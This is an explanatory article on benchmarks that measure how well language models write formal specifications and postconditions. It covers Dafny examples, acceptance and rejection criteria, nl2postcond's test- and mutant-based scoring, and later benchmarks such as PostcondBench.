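# Benchmarks for Language-Model Generation of Formal Specifications and Postconditions

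## What a specification must get right, and why it is hard to score

A formal specification states what a program must do, in logic that a computer can check. Engineers use specifications to test and debug software and, where failure would be serious, to prove that the code is correct. Most software has no formal specification, because writing one takes time and training that few programmers have. Over the past few years, researchers have tried to get language models to write specifications and have built benchmarks to measure how often they succeed. These benchmarks define success differently, so readers need to know which definition a benchmark uses to interpret its scores.

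### Preconditions, postconditions and proof hints

The specification of a single function has two parts. The precondition is a statement of which inputs a caller may give the function. The postcondition is a statement of what must hold between input and output when the function finishes. (For a whole system, such as a network protocol, the specification is a logical model of the behaviour the system may show.) Here is a function that returns the largest element m of a non-empty list, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool:

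```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines form the postcondition that m is at least as large as every element and occurs in the list. A caller can rely on those lines without reading the loop.

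A verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas a test checks only the inputs it is run on. Dafny has a built-in verifier, and separate verifiers exist for Rust (Verus), Java (OpenJML) and C (Frama-C). *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny's verifier works. The verifier works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, which is the exact condition on the starting state under which the code will finish with the postcondition true. It then uses an automatic solver, Z3, to check whether the programmer's precondition implies the weakest precondition.

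The verifier needs help with loops because it cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. The three `invariant` lines provide that help. A loop invariant must be true when the loop starts, remain true after each pass, and be strong enough on exit to imply the postcondition. In the code above, m is always at least as large as each of the first k elements, and when k reaches the length of the list, this becomes the condition in the first `ensures` line. Assertions can also help, since the verifier can use them later in the proof once it has proved them. A lecture file from the University of Utah includes an assertion only to mention one array element, so that the solver applies a "for all" statement to the right case. Invariants and assertions of this sort are proof hints and do not change what the caller can rely on.

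A failed proof is hard to interpret because the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or both may be correct and the solver may lack a hint it needs.

### What a proof leaves open

A successful proof shows that the code meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the user wanted. According to the official Dafny guide, the proof shows that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

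Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes that proviso the central problem. He calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and he argues that models should help close it by turning informal wishes into checkable specifications. The bottleneck, in his account, is judging those specifications, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, had already written that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent. Whether code meets a specification has a definite answer, even when a solver cannot find it, because both are formal objects. The user's intention is not a formal object and exists only in their head, so no amount of computing power can determine whether a specification matches it.

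*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a popular coding benchmark, where the task is to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function could return [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1,3,4], removing both copies. The English description fits both readings. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each, but the programmer meant the second. A verifier could confirm suitable code against either postcondition.

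One remedy is to ask the user, whom Lahiri regards as the only authority on what a program should do. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers on benchmark-sized problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A benchmark that scores thousands of specifications cannot ask a user about each one, so its makers have to settle the intention beforehand and judge every specification against a proxy for it.

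### Acceptance and rejection

Suppose for a moment that the intention were available in full. Write I for the set of behaviours the user wants, where a behaviour is an input x together with an output y that would be right for x. Write S for the set of behaviours the specification allows. A faithful specification has S = I, and Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, split that equation into two inclusions:

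- Acceptance: I ⊆ S. The specification allows all correct behaviour. One that fails here is too strong.
- Rejection: S ⊆ I. The specification rules out all wrong behaviour. One that fails here is too weak.

For a postcondition, both inclusions concern outputs on valid inputs. Acceptance means every correct output satisfies the postcondition, and rejection means every incorrect output violates it. Four candidate postconditions for the largest-element function show the possible errors. The table shows the result of checking each one on the list [3,1,3], where the correct output is 3.

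| Candidate | Postcondition | Output 3 (right) | Output 7 (wrong) | Output 1 (wrong) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | allowed | allowed | allowed | too weak |
| B | m is at least every element | allowed | allowed | ruled out | too weak |
| C | B, and m occurs in the list | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | right |
| D | B, and m occurs exactly once | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | too strong |

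Candidate A is vacuous because any program that finishes without crashing meets it. Candidate B looks like a definition of "largest", but it contains an easy mistake. Course material from the University of Washington warns against the same mistake for two numbers, since |x| + |y| is at least as large as both x and y but is not generally their maximum. Models make this mistake too. Lahiri's 2024 paper reports that human reviewers gave the label "strong" to a Dafny specification for the greatest difference between any two elements of a list, although it required only that the result be no smaller than any such difference.

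C is the specification in the code above. It also appears in *maximum.dfy*, an example file in Debian's Dafny package, with a lemma showing that only one value can satisfy both clauses. D is wrong only when the largest element repeats. It permits no output for such a list, so no program can meet D for every non-empty list, and the correct program above would fail to verify. A specification that no program can meet is also vacuous, in the sense that any claim about "every program that meets it" is trivially true.

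A weak specification is sometimes enough in practice. The Utah lecture file specifies its maximum function with B alone, which is enough because the method that calls it needs only a lower bound on the result. Lahiri also treats partial specifications as useful guardrails and reserves full ones for code that warrants the effort. However, the benchmarks mostly require a specification to capture the full behaviour, which B does not.

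Preconditions have the same two inclusions, applied to inputs alone. Acceptance means that the precondition admits every valid input, and rejection means that it excludes every invalid one. The effects of being too strong or too weak are the reverse of those for postconditions. A precondition that is too strong can let faulty code verify. Suppose a faulty version of the function starts with m := 0 and k := 0. The loop looks at every element, but m begins at 0, which may not be in the list, so the function wrongly returns 0 on [-5,-2]. A precondition that all elements be non-negative excludes valid lists, including every list that exposes the bug, so the faulty program verifies with suitable proof hints. A precondition that is too weak can make correct code fail verification. Without the requirement that the list be non-empty, the correct function fails because an empty list has no a[0].

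Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, found this second problem in an existing set of generated postconditions. The function in question returns the largest prime factor of n, and its author assumed that n was greater than 1 and not prime. The model had written a postcondition and no precondition. CrossHair, a verifier for Python, then reported a bug at n = 1 in code that was perfectly correct for the inputs its author had in mind. (The postcondition was also too weak. It asked for a prime factor and forgot "largest".)

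Agarwal and colleagues illustrate all four errors with binary search, where the task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, or return -1 if the number is absent. A precondition that requires strictly increasing values excludes valid arrays with repeats, while one that checks only the array's length allows unsorted ones. A postcondition may fail to allow -1 as a correct result, or it may accept any position where the number occurs instead of only the leftmost.

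### Three tasks that go by similar names

Papers on "specification generation" cover at least three jobs, and a high score in one is weak evidence about the others.

In the task closest to the intent gap, the model writes a specification from an English description, usually along with the function's name and its input and output types. Likely errors are misreadings, omitted edge cases and wrong guesses where the description is ambiguous.

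A model can also write the specification from code. The code gives it more information, but creates a risk that the description task lacks: the model may record the code's bugs as intended behavior. Given the faulty program that starts from 0, it might write that m is the largest of 0 and the elements of the list. This describes the code exactly, so the verifier will confirm it with suitable hints, even though the specification now requires the bug.

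How often this happens is in dispute. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, gave DeepSeek-R1, in its January 2025 version, a suite of 50 C programs built to set implementation against intention, and generated three specifications per program. They report that the model almost always spotted the bugs and specified the intended behaviour, even without any context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, got a less comforting result in October 2026 with 903 incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems. Their models saw the English requirement as well as the code, and nobody told them that the code was wrong. Some of the resulting specifications passed verification on the wrong program, which a faithful specification cannot do. The researchers sorted these, by running them on test cases,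 into ones that were merely too weak and ones that had followed the faulty code:

| Model (October 2026) | Passed on a wrong program | Followed the faulty code | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Many of Granberry and colleagues' programs were textbook routines, such as binary search and string reversal, whose purpose a model can recall once it recognises them. That is harder with contest solutions. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode, whereas DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers. The risk therefore probably depends a good deal on whether the model can work out a program's purpose from something other than the faulty lines. A benchmark that supplies only correct code cannot measure this risk, because a specification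 that copies correct code also matches the intention.

The remaining task is to add proof hints under a fixed specification. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) strip the invariants and assertions from verified Dafny programs and ask a model to put back enough of them for the proof to succeed. The `requires` and `ensures` lines stay in place, so the benchmark tests proving, and the model never has to decide what the program should do. Loughridge and colleagues list translating natural language into specifications among the things their benchmark does not assess.

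### The names conflict

Researchers mostly agree on the two directions but use conflicting names for them. Endres and colleagues call acceptance "correctness" and rejection "completeness", as do Zhang and Zhai (2026) in *POSTCONDBENCH* and Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *CodeSpecBench*. Lahiri's 2026 article and ATLAS, a pipeline that produces verified Dafny programs, use "soundness" for acceptance. Agarwal and colleagues use "soundness" for rejection, as do Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) for postconditions in *VERINA*, a benchmark in the proof language Lean.

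| Source | Postcondition allows right outputs | Postcondition rules out wrong outputs | Precondition admits valid inputs | Precondition excludes invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues; Zhang and Zhai | correctness | completeness | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | correctness | completeness | correctness | completeness |
| Lahiri; Bakšys and colleagues | soundness | completeness | – | – |
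| Richter and Wehrheim | soundness | completeness | part of completeness | soundness |
| Ye and colleagues | completeness | soundness | soundness | completeness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | completeness | soundness | completeness | soundness |

A dash means that the source has no separate definition for preconditions.

The last two rows use the same labels for postconditions but opposite labels for preconditions. Ye and colleagues give the example of a function that deletes the element at index k from an array, where the correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. If a model writes "k is less than the size minus one", the precondition excludes the last valid index, and they call it unsound. If the model writes "k is less than the size plus one", the precondition allows an invalid index, and they call it incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues would call the first incomplete and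 the second unsound.

Both usages are valid because they describe different sets. Agarwal and colleagues compare sets of inputs, so they call a precondition incomplete if it leaves out valid inputs. Ye and colleagues compare sets of programs, and they call the same precondition unsound because it requires less of a program, which lets more programs meet the specification, including wrong ones. Richter and Wehrheim also consider programs, but they define soundness in terms of bug reports, so a contract is sound if every violation reveals a real bug. This requires a precondition that admits only valid inputs and a postcondition that allows the right outputs, a combination that Ye and colleagues call complete.

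The term "completeness" can also be misleading. Zhang and Zhai count a postcondition as complete only if it is also correct, so their completeness rate can never exceed their correctness rate. Candidate D rules out every wrong output, but it would score zero on both if the tests included a list with a repeated maximum. The terms "acceptance" and "rejection" avoid most of this confusion.

### What benchmarks use in place of intent

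Since the set I cannot be obtained, every benchmark replaces it with something a machine or a reviewer can consult. The most common choice is a set of tests, which pair inputs with known correct outputs that the specification must allow. Tests mainly check acceptance, and only on the inputs they include, so a suite in which the largest element never repeats would pass candidate D. To check rejection, benchmark makers add wrong behaviour, usually by running mutants, which are faulty versions of a correct program. The choice of mutants also matters, because if every mutant returns an element that is too small, B rejects them all and scores as well as C.

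Other benchmarks use a verifier to check whether some code provably meets the specification. This check covers all inputs, but A passes easily. Still others compare the generated specification with a reference that they treat as correct, usually one an expert wrote. Agarwal and colleagues object that expert specifications are expensive to produce. Lahiri adds in a 2024 paper that testing only for equivalence is too strict, because a nearly complete specification fails just as `ensures true` does.

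The last resort is to have a human or model read the specification and judge it, but a judge can miss flaws. Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. But it did not require the result to contain all the common elements, so an empty list would always satisfy it. Lahiri exposed the flaw by changing a test's correct output from [4,5] to [4] and finding that Dafny still accepted it.

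## nl2postcond: scoring postconditions with tests and buggy programs

The most direct way to judge a postcondition is to run it. Endres and colleagues did this in their 2023 study, nl2postcond, and later researchers have reused its prompts and mutants as a baseline. Its scores are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat (an open model with 16 billion parameters), so they are out of date, but the scoring method is still in use.

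Each problem has an English description, a reference implementation and a set of test inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the description and the function's header, and in some runs the reference implementation as well. It never sees the tests.
2. It returns an assertion, in the function's own programming language, that relates the inputs to the return value. For the largest-element function in Python, candidate C would be `assert m in a and all(x <= m for x in a)`.
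3. The researchers run the reference implementation on every test input to get the right output, then evaluate the assertion on each pair of input and output.
4. The postcondition passes if the assertion is true for every pair.

This measures acceptance, using the tests as a proxy for all legal inputs. Endres and colleagues call that a pragmatic choice, because covering every input would require a verifier and often some manual proof. Without explicit instructions in the prompt, the models tended to return checks of single inputs or code with side effects.

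### The accept@k estimator

A model gives different answers to the same prompt, so Endres and colleagues drew ten postconditions for each problem and prompt. They report accept@k, the expected chance that at least one of k sampled postconditions passes all the tests. The model for it was pass@k, a measure for generated code that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated as follows. Suppose c of n samples pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. So for one problem

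accept@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the reported score is the average over all problems. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five postconditions, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The counting formula is unbiased because every group of k samples out of the n is itself a fair draw of k from the model. Substituting the observed pass rate of 0.3 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, with k = 5, gives 0.83, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The observed rate varies from one batch of ten to the next, and because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, the resulting errors do not cancel.

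At k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the pass rate. At k = 10, with ten samples, it equals 1 whenever any postcondition passes, so accept@10 is the share of problems with at least one success. It therefore reflects the success rate of a user who can tell which of the ten postconditions is good. For generated code, a user with tests can often make that choice. Someone who wants a postcondition because no trusted implementation exists yet has less evidence to choose with, so accept@1 is closer to the success rate they would get.

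### The bug-completeness score

Candidate A, `assert True`, gets a perfect accept@k. To measure rejection, Endres and colleagues run each passing postcondition against mutants. A postcondition kills a mutant if the assertion is false for the mutant's output on at least one test. With T for the test inputs and M for the set of mutants, the score is

bug-completeness = |{p ∈ M : post(i, p(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|

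They compute it only for postconditions that have already passed the tests. Otherwise `assert False` would win.

Testers usually make mutants by changing an operator in a correct program, for example turning `a[k] > m` into `a[k] < m`. Endres and colleagues objected that such a mutant is only one or two edits away from the correct code, whereas a real mistake can be a completely different program. They also argued that operator edits miss subtle errors that arise when somebody writes the function with another kind of loop or another library call. They therefore asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each problem, at a high sampling temperature, and kept the ones that failed a test as "natural" mutants. Some problems yielded few of these, so they requested 200 more programs with a deliberate error. After removing duplicates, they had between 4 and 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55.

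The deliberate errors were easier to catch. With one prompt, GPT-4's postconditions killed 52% of all mutants but only 40% of the natural ones. A benchmark that relies on planted bugs will therefore tend to score specifications too highly. Later benchmarks, including Zhang and Zhai's PostcondBench, CodeSpecBench and Verus-SpecGym, also measure whether specifications accept correct behaviour and reject wrong behaviour, but they take the wrong behaviour from other sources.

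### Scoring the four candidates

This example uses two tests for the largest-element function, [2,5,3] and [4,1,2], and five mutants. The table shows each program's outputs and which candidate postconditions detect the fault.

| Program | On [2,5,3] | On [4,1,2] | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | 5 | 4 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Returns the first element | 2 | 4 | missed | killed | killed | killed |
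| Returns the last element | 3 | 2 | missed | killed | killed | killed |
| Returns the smallest element | 2 | 1 | missed | killed | killed | killed |
| Returns zero | 0 | 0 | missed | killed | killed | killed |
| Returns the largest plus one | 6 | 5 | missed | missed | killed | killed |
| Bug-completeness | | | 0/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

All four candidates have perfect acceptance. A's weakness shows up on the mutants, and B's shows up only on the one that overshoots. Without that program, B would score 4 out of 4, the same as C, because every remaining fault makes the result too small.

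D is wrong but gets full marks on both measures, because neither list contains a tie. More mutants would not help, since D's fault is that it forbids a correct output. Only a test such as [3,1,3] can reveal this. With that test in the suite, D would fail acceptance and receive no bug-completeness score.

How Endres and colleagues removed duplicate mutants affects the score. Their formal definition requires only that any two mutants differ in output on some test, which all five do. In the experiment, however, they kept only one mutant for each set of failed tests. Four of the five programs above fail both tests, so only one of the four would stay, and B would score 2 out of 2 unless that one was the overshooting program. Hundreds of tests allow many more patterns of failure, but if two programs are wrong on every input, only one of them is kept, however different their mistakes.

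### The EvalPlus results

For the main experiment, Endres and colleagues used EvalPlus, which has the same 164 Python problems as the older coding benchmark HumanEval and many more tests: about 775 per problem on average, against 7.7. They compared four prompts. The "base" prompt asked for a postcondition that captures the function's behaviour, and the "simple" prompt asked for one that captures only some aspect of it. Each came with and without the reference implementation. Three models, four prompts and ten samples per problem made 19,680 postconditions. GPT-4 did best:

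| GPT-4 prompt (2023) | accept@1 | accept@10 | Natural mutants killed | All mutants killed | Problems with a postcondition that passed and killed every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, description only | 0.63 | 0.88 | 81% | 85% | 61.6% |
| Base, with reference | 0.71 | 0.91 | 78% | 82% | 58.0% |
| Simple, description only | 0.77 | 0.96 | 40% | 52% | 26.2% |
| Simple, with reference | 0.76 | 0.96 | 47% | 56% | 29.3% |

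GPT-3.5's accept@1 ran from 0.46 to 0.56 and StarChat's from 0.20 to 0.25.

Simple prompts raised acceptance for every model and mostly lowered rejection, since weaker claims are easier to get right but catch fewer bugs. One problem is to write a function that replaces spaces in a string with underscores, and longer runs of spaces with a hyphen. Under the base prompt, GPT-4 wrote an incorrect postcondition for the whole rule. Under the simple prompt, it wrote that the result contains no spaces, which is true but would also hold for a function that returns an empty string.

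Endres and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems, and that correct postconditions could catch up to 81% of buggy programs. These are the study's best-known figures, but because of this trade-off, no single prompt achieved both. The 96% comes from the simple prompt and the 81% from the base prompt. The last column of the table is a better guide to what GPT-4 could do in 2023. Given ten tries, it wrote a postcondition that passed every test and killed every mutant for about three in five problems.

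Showing the model the reference implementation did not significantly change acceptance (p = 0.42). Bug-completeness was about five points higher with the code in the prompt, just short of significance (p = 0.06). Endres and colleagues suggest a troubling reason for this gain, discussed below.

They also sorted 900 of GPT-4's postconditions by form, all from the simple prompt without the reference implementation. A third combined several checks, so one postcondition could count under more than one form. The most common form, a type check such as "the result is an integer", appeared in 47% of them but killed only 14% of natural mutants on average. That is unsurprising when the function header already states the type and most wrong programs still return that type. Bounds such as "the result is at least 0" appeared in 31% and killed 23%. Equations between the result and an expression over the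 input appeared in 17.5% and killed 82%. The form of a postcondition had little bearing on whether it passed the tests, so passing alone would not have distinguished the nearly useless forms from the strong ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2024) used the differences between forms to grade code models, on the grounds that different types of postcondition require different levels of ability.

### How far the tests can be trusted

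Endres and colleagues checked their acceptance measure by hand. Of the 900 labelled postconditions, 1.1% were wrong but had passed the EvalPlus tests, and all of these came from a single problem whose tests missed some negative inputs. They report that 7% of GPT-4's accept@10 successes would have been false with the smaller HumanEval test suites. They conclude that passing the tests approximates correctness reasonably well on EvalPlus, but less well on HumanEval.

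That is good evidence that more tests help, though the two percentages measure different things. The 1.1% is a share of individual postconditions, which people checked by hand, with one researcher labelling 670 of the 900 alone. The 7% concerns accept@10, which counts problems. The hand-checked sample also came entirely from the simple prompt, whose postconditions tend to claim little. A postcondition such as "the result is a list" will rarely be false on an untested input. The base prompt produces postconditions that claim more, which leaves more room for a mistake like the one in D, so 1.1% may well be too low for them.

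The study had no equivalent check on how well postconditions reject buggy programs. Its comparison of natural and deliberate mutants shows that the score depends on where the bugs come from, but it doesn't measure how often a postcondition that killed every mutant was still too weak. Endres and colleagues acknowledge that no set of mutants can represent every possible bug.

### Postconditions that repeat the program

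For the largest-element function, a model could write `assert m == max(a)`. This is equivalent to C, passes every test and kills every mutant, but it just reimplements the function and compares the result with `m`. Endres and colleagues saw more such postconditions when the prompt included the reference implementation, and they think this explains the higher bug-completeness. Even without the reference implementation, GPT-4 often answered the base prompt by trying to write a full working solution.

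A re-implementation can still be useful. If the model wrote it from the description alone, it serves as a separate check on the code, and any disagreement points to an error in one of them. It is less useful if the model saw the code and may have copied it, which the scoring cannot penalise when the code is correct. A model can also reproduce a solution it memorised in training. EvalPlus was in StarChat's training data and may have been in GPT-4's. Endres and colleagues reply that the benchmark contains no postconditions to memorise. This is fair for most forms of postcondition, but a model only needs to remember the solution to write a re-implementation.

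Copying also goes wrong when several outputs are acceptable. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses a contest problem about placing a bomb so that it destroys every wall in a grid, where several positions may work. A postcondition that computes one of them and requires the output to equal it would be too strong in the same way as D, and a benchmark that has only the reference implementation's answer would accept it. nl2postcond assumes that the reference implementation gives a single fixed output for each input, and it has no record of other acceptable outputs.

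### Later runs on the same problems

In February 2026, Le, Pham and colleagues reran the method for *SpecMind* on the original mutants, using Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout with the reference implementation provided. On a single attempt, 73.3% of the model's postconditions passed the tests, and they killed 36.0% of mutants. GPT-4's postconditions killed 82% in 2023 under the base prompt with the reference. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Endres and colleagues average the GPT-4 figure only over postconditions that pass.

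One example shows what a single attempt tends to leave out. The function returns the greatest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. Llama 4 Scout's postcondition required only that the result be −1 or a positive number from the list. It didn't check the number's frequency, require it to be the greatest, or specify when −1 is correct, so a program that always returned −1 would satisfy it.

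Le and colleagues then let the model check its assertions against the tests and mutants and revise them before submitting. With up to 12 turns, the scores rose to 99.4% and 89.6%. Drawing up to 12 independent postconditions and keeping the best reached only 84.9% and 52.6%, so feedback helped more than extra attempts did. But the feedback came from the same tests and mutants that define the score, which nl2postcond had kept hidden. The 89.6% therefore shows how well a model can write postconditions when it can check them against the scorer. That is useful to a developer who has working code and wants to protect it against later mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could write the postcondition from a description.

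Lee and Heo published another rerun in June 2026 that created wrong behaviour in a different way, by shuffling the correct outputs among the inputs. A specification had to allow every correct pair and rule out more than half of the shuffled ones. On the EvalPlus problems, 86 of 164 postconditions from the base prompt and 83 from the simple prompt met both conditions. On 127 harder contest problems, only 24 and 21 did. The threshold of one half is lenient. Candidate B would rule out about half of the shuffled pairs, because it rejects outputs that are too small but allows those that are too large. When Lee and Heo raised the threshold, the simple prompt's results fell sharply.

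Their own system, Expecto, met both conditions on 103 and 59 problems. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to build a specification from the top down. The model states the overall condition in terms of smaller predicates, then defines those one at a time, while a solver checks each step against three example input-output pairs. None of these reruns includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Catching real bugs

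A model's failed attempts at short exercises may not resemble the bugs in working software. Endres and colleagues therefore used Defects4J, a collection of 835 historical bugs from 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the fixed code and a test suite that includes at least one test exposing the fault. They kept the 525 bugs they could reproduce with Java 8. These bugs involved changes to 840 methods. For each method, GPT-4 and StarChat each wrote ten simple postconditions from the comments alone and ten more when also given the faulty code, 33,600 in total.

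A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed method and failed at least one on the faulty method. A bug counted as caught if any postcondition for any of its methods managed this. By that rule they caught 64 of 525 bugs, or 12.2%. The number pools both models and both prompts, so each method had 40 chances. The best single setting, GPT-4 with the faulty code in view, caught 47 bugs, or 9%. (The study's first version, *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models* (2023), put the total at 70 bugs. The later version counts 64 bugs in 70 methods.)

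GPT-4 caught only 35 bugs when it worked from the comments alone. Seeing the faulty code helped more than it misled, probably because Java comments often omit details. Some of the successful postconditions were very weak. In one project, a method that supplies a starting value for a probability calculation could return a negative number, and GPT-4 caught the bug with `returnValue >= 0`. A postcondition with a low bug-completeness score can still be useful if it rules out the bug that occurred.

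The counting rule uses the fixed version of the code to discard bad postconditions, but a developer looking for a bug has no fixed version. In GPT-4's best setting, 73% of its postconditions compiled and 39% passed the tests on the fixed code. About a third of the postconditions would therefore compile but wrongly flag correct code, and the developer would have to separate these false alarms from real bugs.

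Endres and colleagues compared their results with two older tools. TOGA, a neural system that predicts what a test should check, had found 42 of the same 525 bugs, only five of which nl2postcond also found. TOGA mostly found missing or unexpected exceptions, which nl2postcond does not model. It missed 52 of the 64 bugs nl2postcond found because its automatically generated tests never reached the faulty code. nl2postcond used the developers' own bug-exposing tests, so this part of the comparison is uneven. The other tool, Daikon, infers postconditions by watching a program run. On the 101 bugs found by nl2postcond or TOGA, it had three successes under the counting rule, but two of those three postconditions were false. One required a result to always be about 1.0 or 1.5, because the tests had produced only those values. It passed every test on the fixed code, just as D passes when no list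 has a tie.

A postcondition can help locate a bug that a test already exposes, as Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) show in *SpecProbe*. When a test fails, the error report lists the methods that were running, but the faulty one may have returned its bad value long before. SpecProbe wraps a method so that the program checks the postcondition as soon as the method returns. It also saves values from before the call, so a postcondition can check, for example, that adding an item makes a list one longer. Zhang and colleagues caught 80 of 726 Defects4J bugs (11%), and for 95% of those the original error report did not mention the method that the postcondition checked. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 examples, and its postconditions passed the tests on the first attempt 43% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4o.

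Lee and Heo reran the experiment on Defects4J with a stricter count, using one specification per method instead of ten, and got lower figures. On 501 methods from 336 bugs, the base prompt produced 6 specifications that accepted correct behaviour and caught the bug, the simple prompt 14, and Expecto 42. Expecto's most common failure on this real software, by far, was writing specifications that were too weak. For 401 of the methods, its specification accepted all the correct behaviour but missed the bug.

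Richter and Wehrheim found an error in the reference code. The function approximates a square root, and its documentation specifies a precision of `eps`. The nl2postcond prompt produced the natural postcondition, that the square of the result differs from the input by less than `eps`. The code did not meet that precision, and they reported the inconsistency to the dataset's developers. Because nl2postcond's scoring treats the reference implementation as correct, a test that exposed the discrepancy would have counted against the postcondition.

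In another of their examples, GPT-5 Chat, given the nl2postcond prompt in 2025, left out the assumption that a function's inputs are times on a 24-hour clock. As with the prime-factor function, this missing precondition can lead a verifier to report a false bug, but it does not lower the nl2postcond score because the tests contain only legal inputs.

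## Later test-based benchmarks and their sources of wrong behaviour

Endres and colleagues calculated their rejection score using incorrect outputs from GPT-3.5's failed programs. Four benchmarks published between March and May 2026 get incorrect outputs from other sources, and how strong a specification looks can depend on the source.

Candidate B, for example, gets a full score if every fault makes the largest-element function return a value that is too small. Changing one operator or constant in the Dafny program tends to have that effect, because m only takes values from the list. Someone who writes the function from scratch may instead start m at 0, which makes the result too large on an all-negative list, and B accepts that result.

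Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, test 24 models on 40 small Python tasks. The other three benchmarks are PostcondBench, CodeSpecBench and Verus-SpecGym.

| Source of wrong behaviour | Used by | What decides that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator mutants: a tool makes one small edit to correct code | Zhang and Zhai; Prasetya and colleagues | the project's own tests; an expert's postcondition |
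| Model-written faults: a model rewrites one line of correct code | Zhang and Zhai | the project's own tests |
| Failed model solutions: a model tries to solve the task and gets it wrong | Chen and colleagues | comparison with the expected output |
| Pre-fix versions: real code from before a bug fix | Chen and colleagues | tests that fail before the fix and pass after it |
| Human adversarial inputs: a contestant tries to break a rival's program | Agarwal and colleagues | the contest site's checker |

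### Small edits to real methods

Zhang and Zhai built PostcondBench from 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, in 121 open-source projects. They wanted many faulty versions of each method, but collections of real bugs usually have only one per fix, so they made their own, called mutants. Some mutants follow the rules of standard mutation tools, which change a condition, delete a call or return nothing in place of the result. GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by rewriting a single condition, loop header or method call to introduce a defect. Zhang and Zhai kept a mutant only if it failed the project's tests without crashing in normal use. The Python methods have 26.6 mutants each on average and the Java methods 21.9.

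The model writes a set of postconditions in icontract (a Python library) or JML (a specification language for Java). The set passes acceptance if all of its postconditions hold on every test of the original method, and achieves full rejection if it also kills every mutant. A set that leaves even one mutant alive earns no point for full rejection, whereas nl2postcond's bug-completeness score gives partial credit.

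| Model (published May 2026) | Acceptance, one sample | Full rejection, one sample | Acceptance, five samples | Full rejection, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.483 | 0.255 | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.629 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 0.292 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.214 | 0.094 | 0.395 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.110 | 0.044 | 0.204 | 0.064 |

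Claude leads on acceptance and GPT-5 on rejection. Just over half of GPT-5's accepted sets killed every mutant, compared with a third of Claude's.

These figures are averages over three prompts, which gave the model the method's comment, its code, or both. The comment-only prompt is the closest to writing a specification from intent, and full rejection with that prompt was 0.177 for GPT-5 and 0.150 for Claude. With the code alone, which a model can restate, full rejection was 0.290 for GPT-5 and 0.234 for Claude.

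Zhang and Zhai read 50 failures by GPT-5 and Claude to learn why sets failed acceptance. In 54% of them, the model had misused the specification language. The most common Java mistake was applying `\old`, which refers to a value from before the method ran, to variables that did not exist at that point. In another 34%, the specification required behaviour that neither the code nor the comment supports, which is the fault in candidate D. For example, the comment on one method says that it removes repeated and trailing underscores, but Claude's postcondition also forbade leading ones.

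Problems with notation are fairly easy to fix. When Zhang and Zhai added a short grammar guide to the prompt that contained both comment and code, acceptance rose from 0.520 to 0.767 for GPT-5 and from 0.650 to 0.814 for Claude. Full rejection improved less, from 0.298 to 0.400 for GPT-5 and from 0.237 to 0.283 for Claude.

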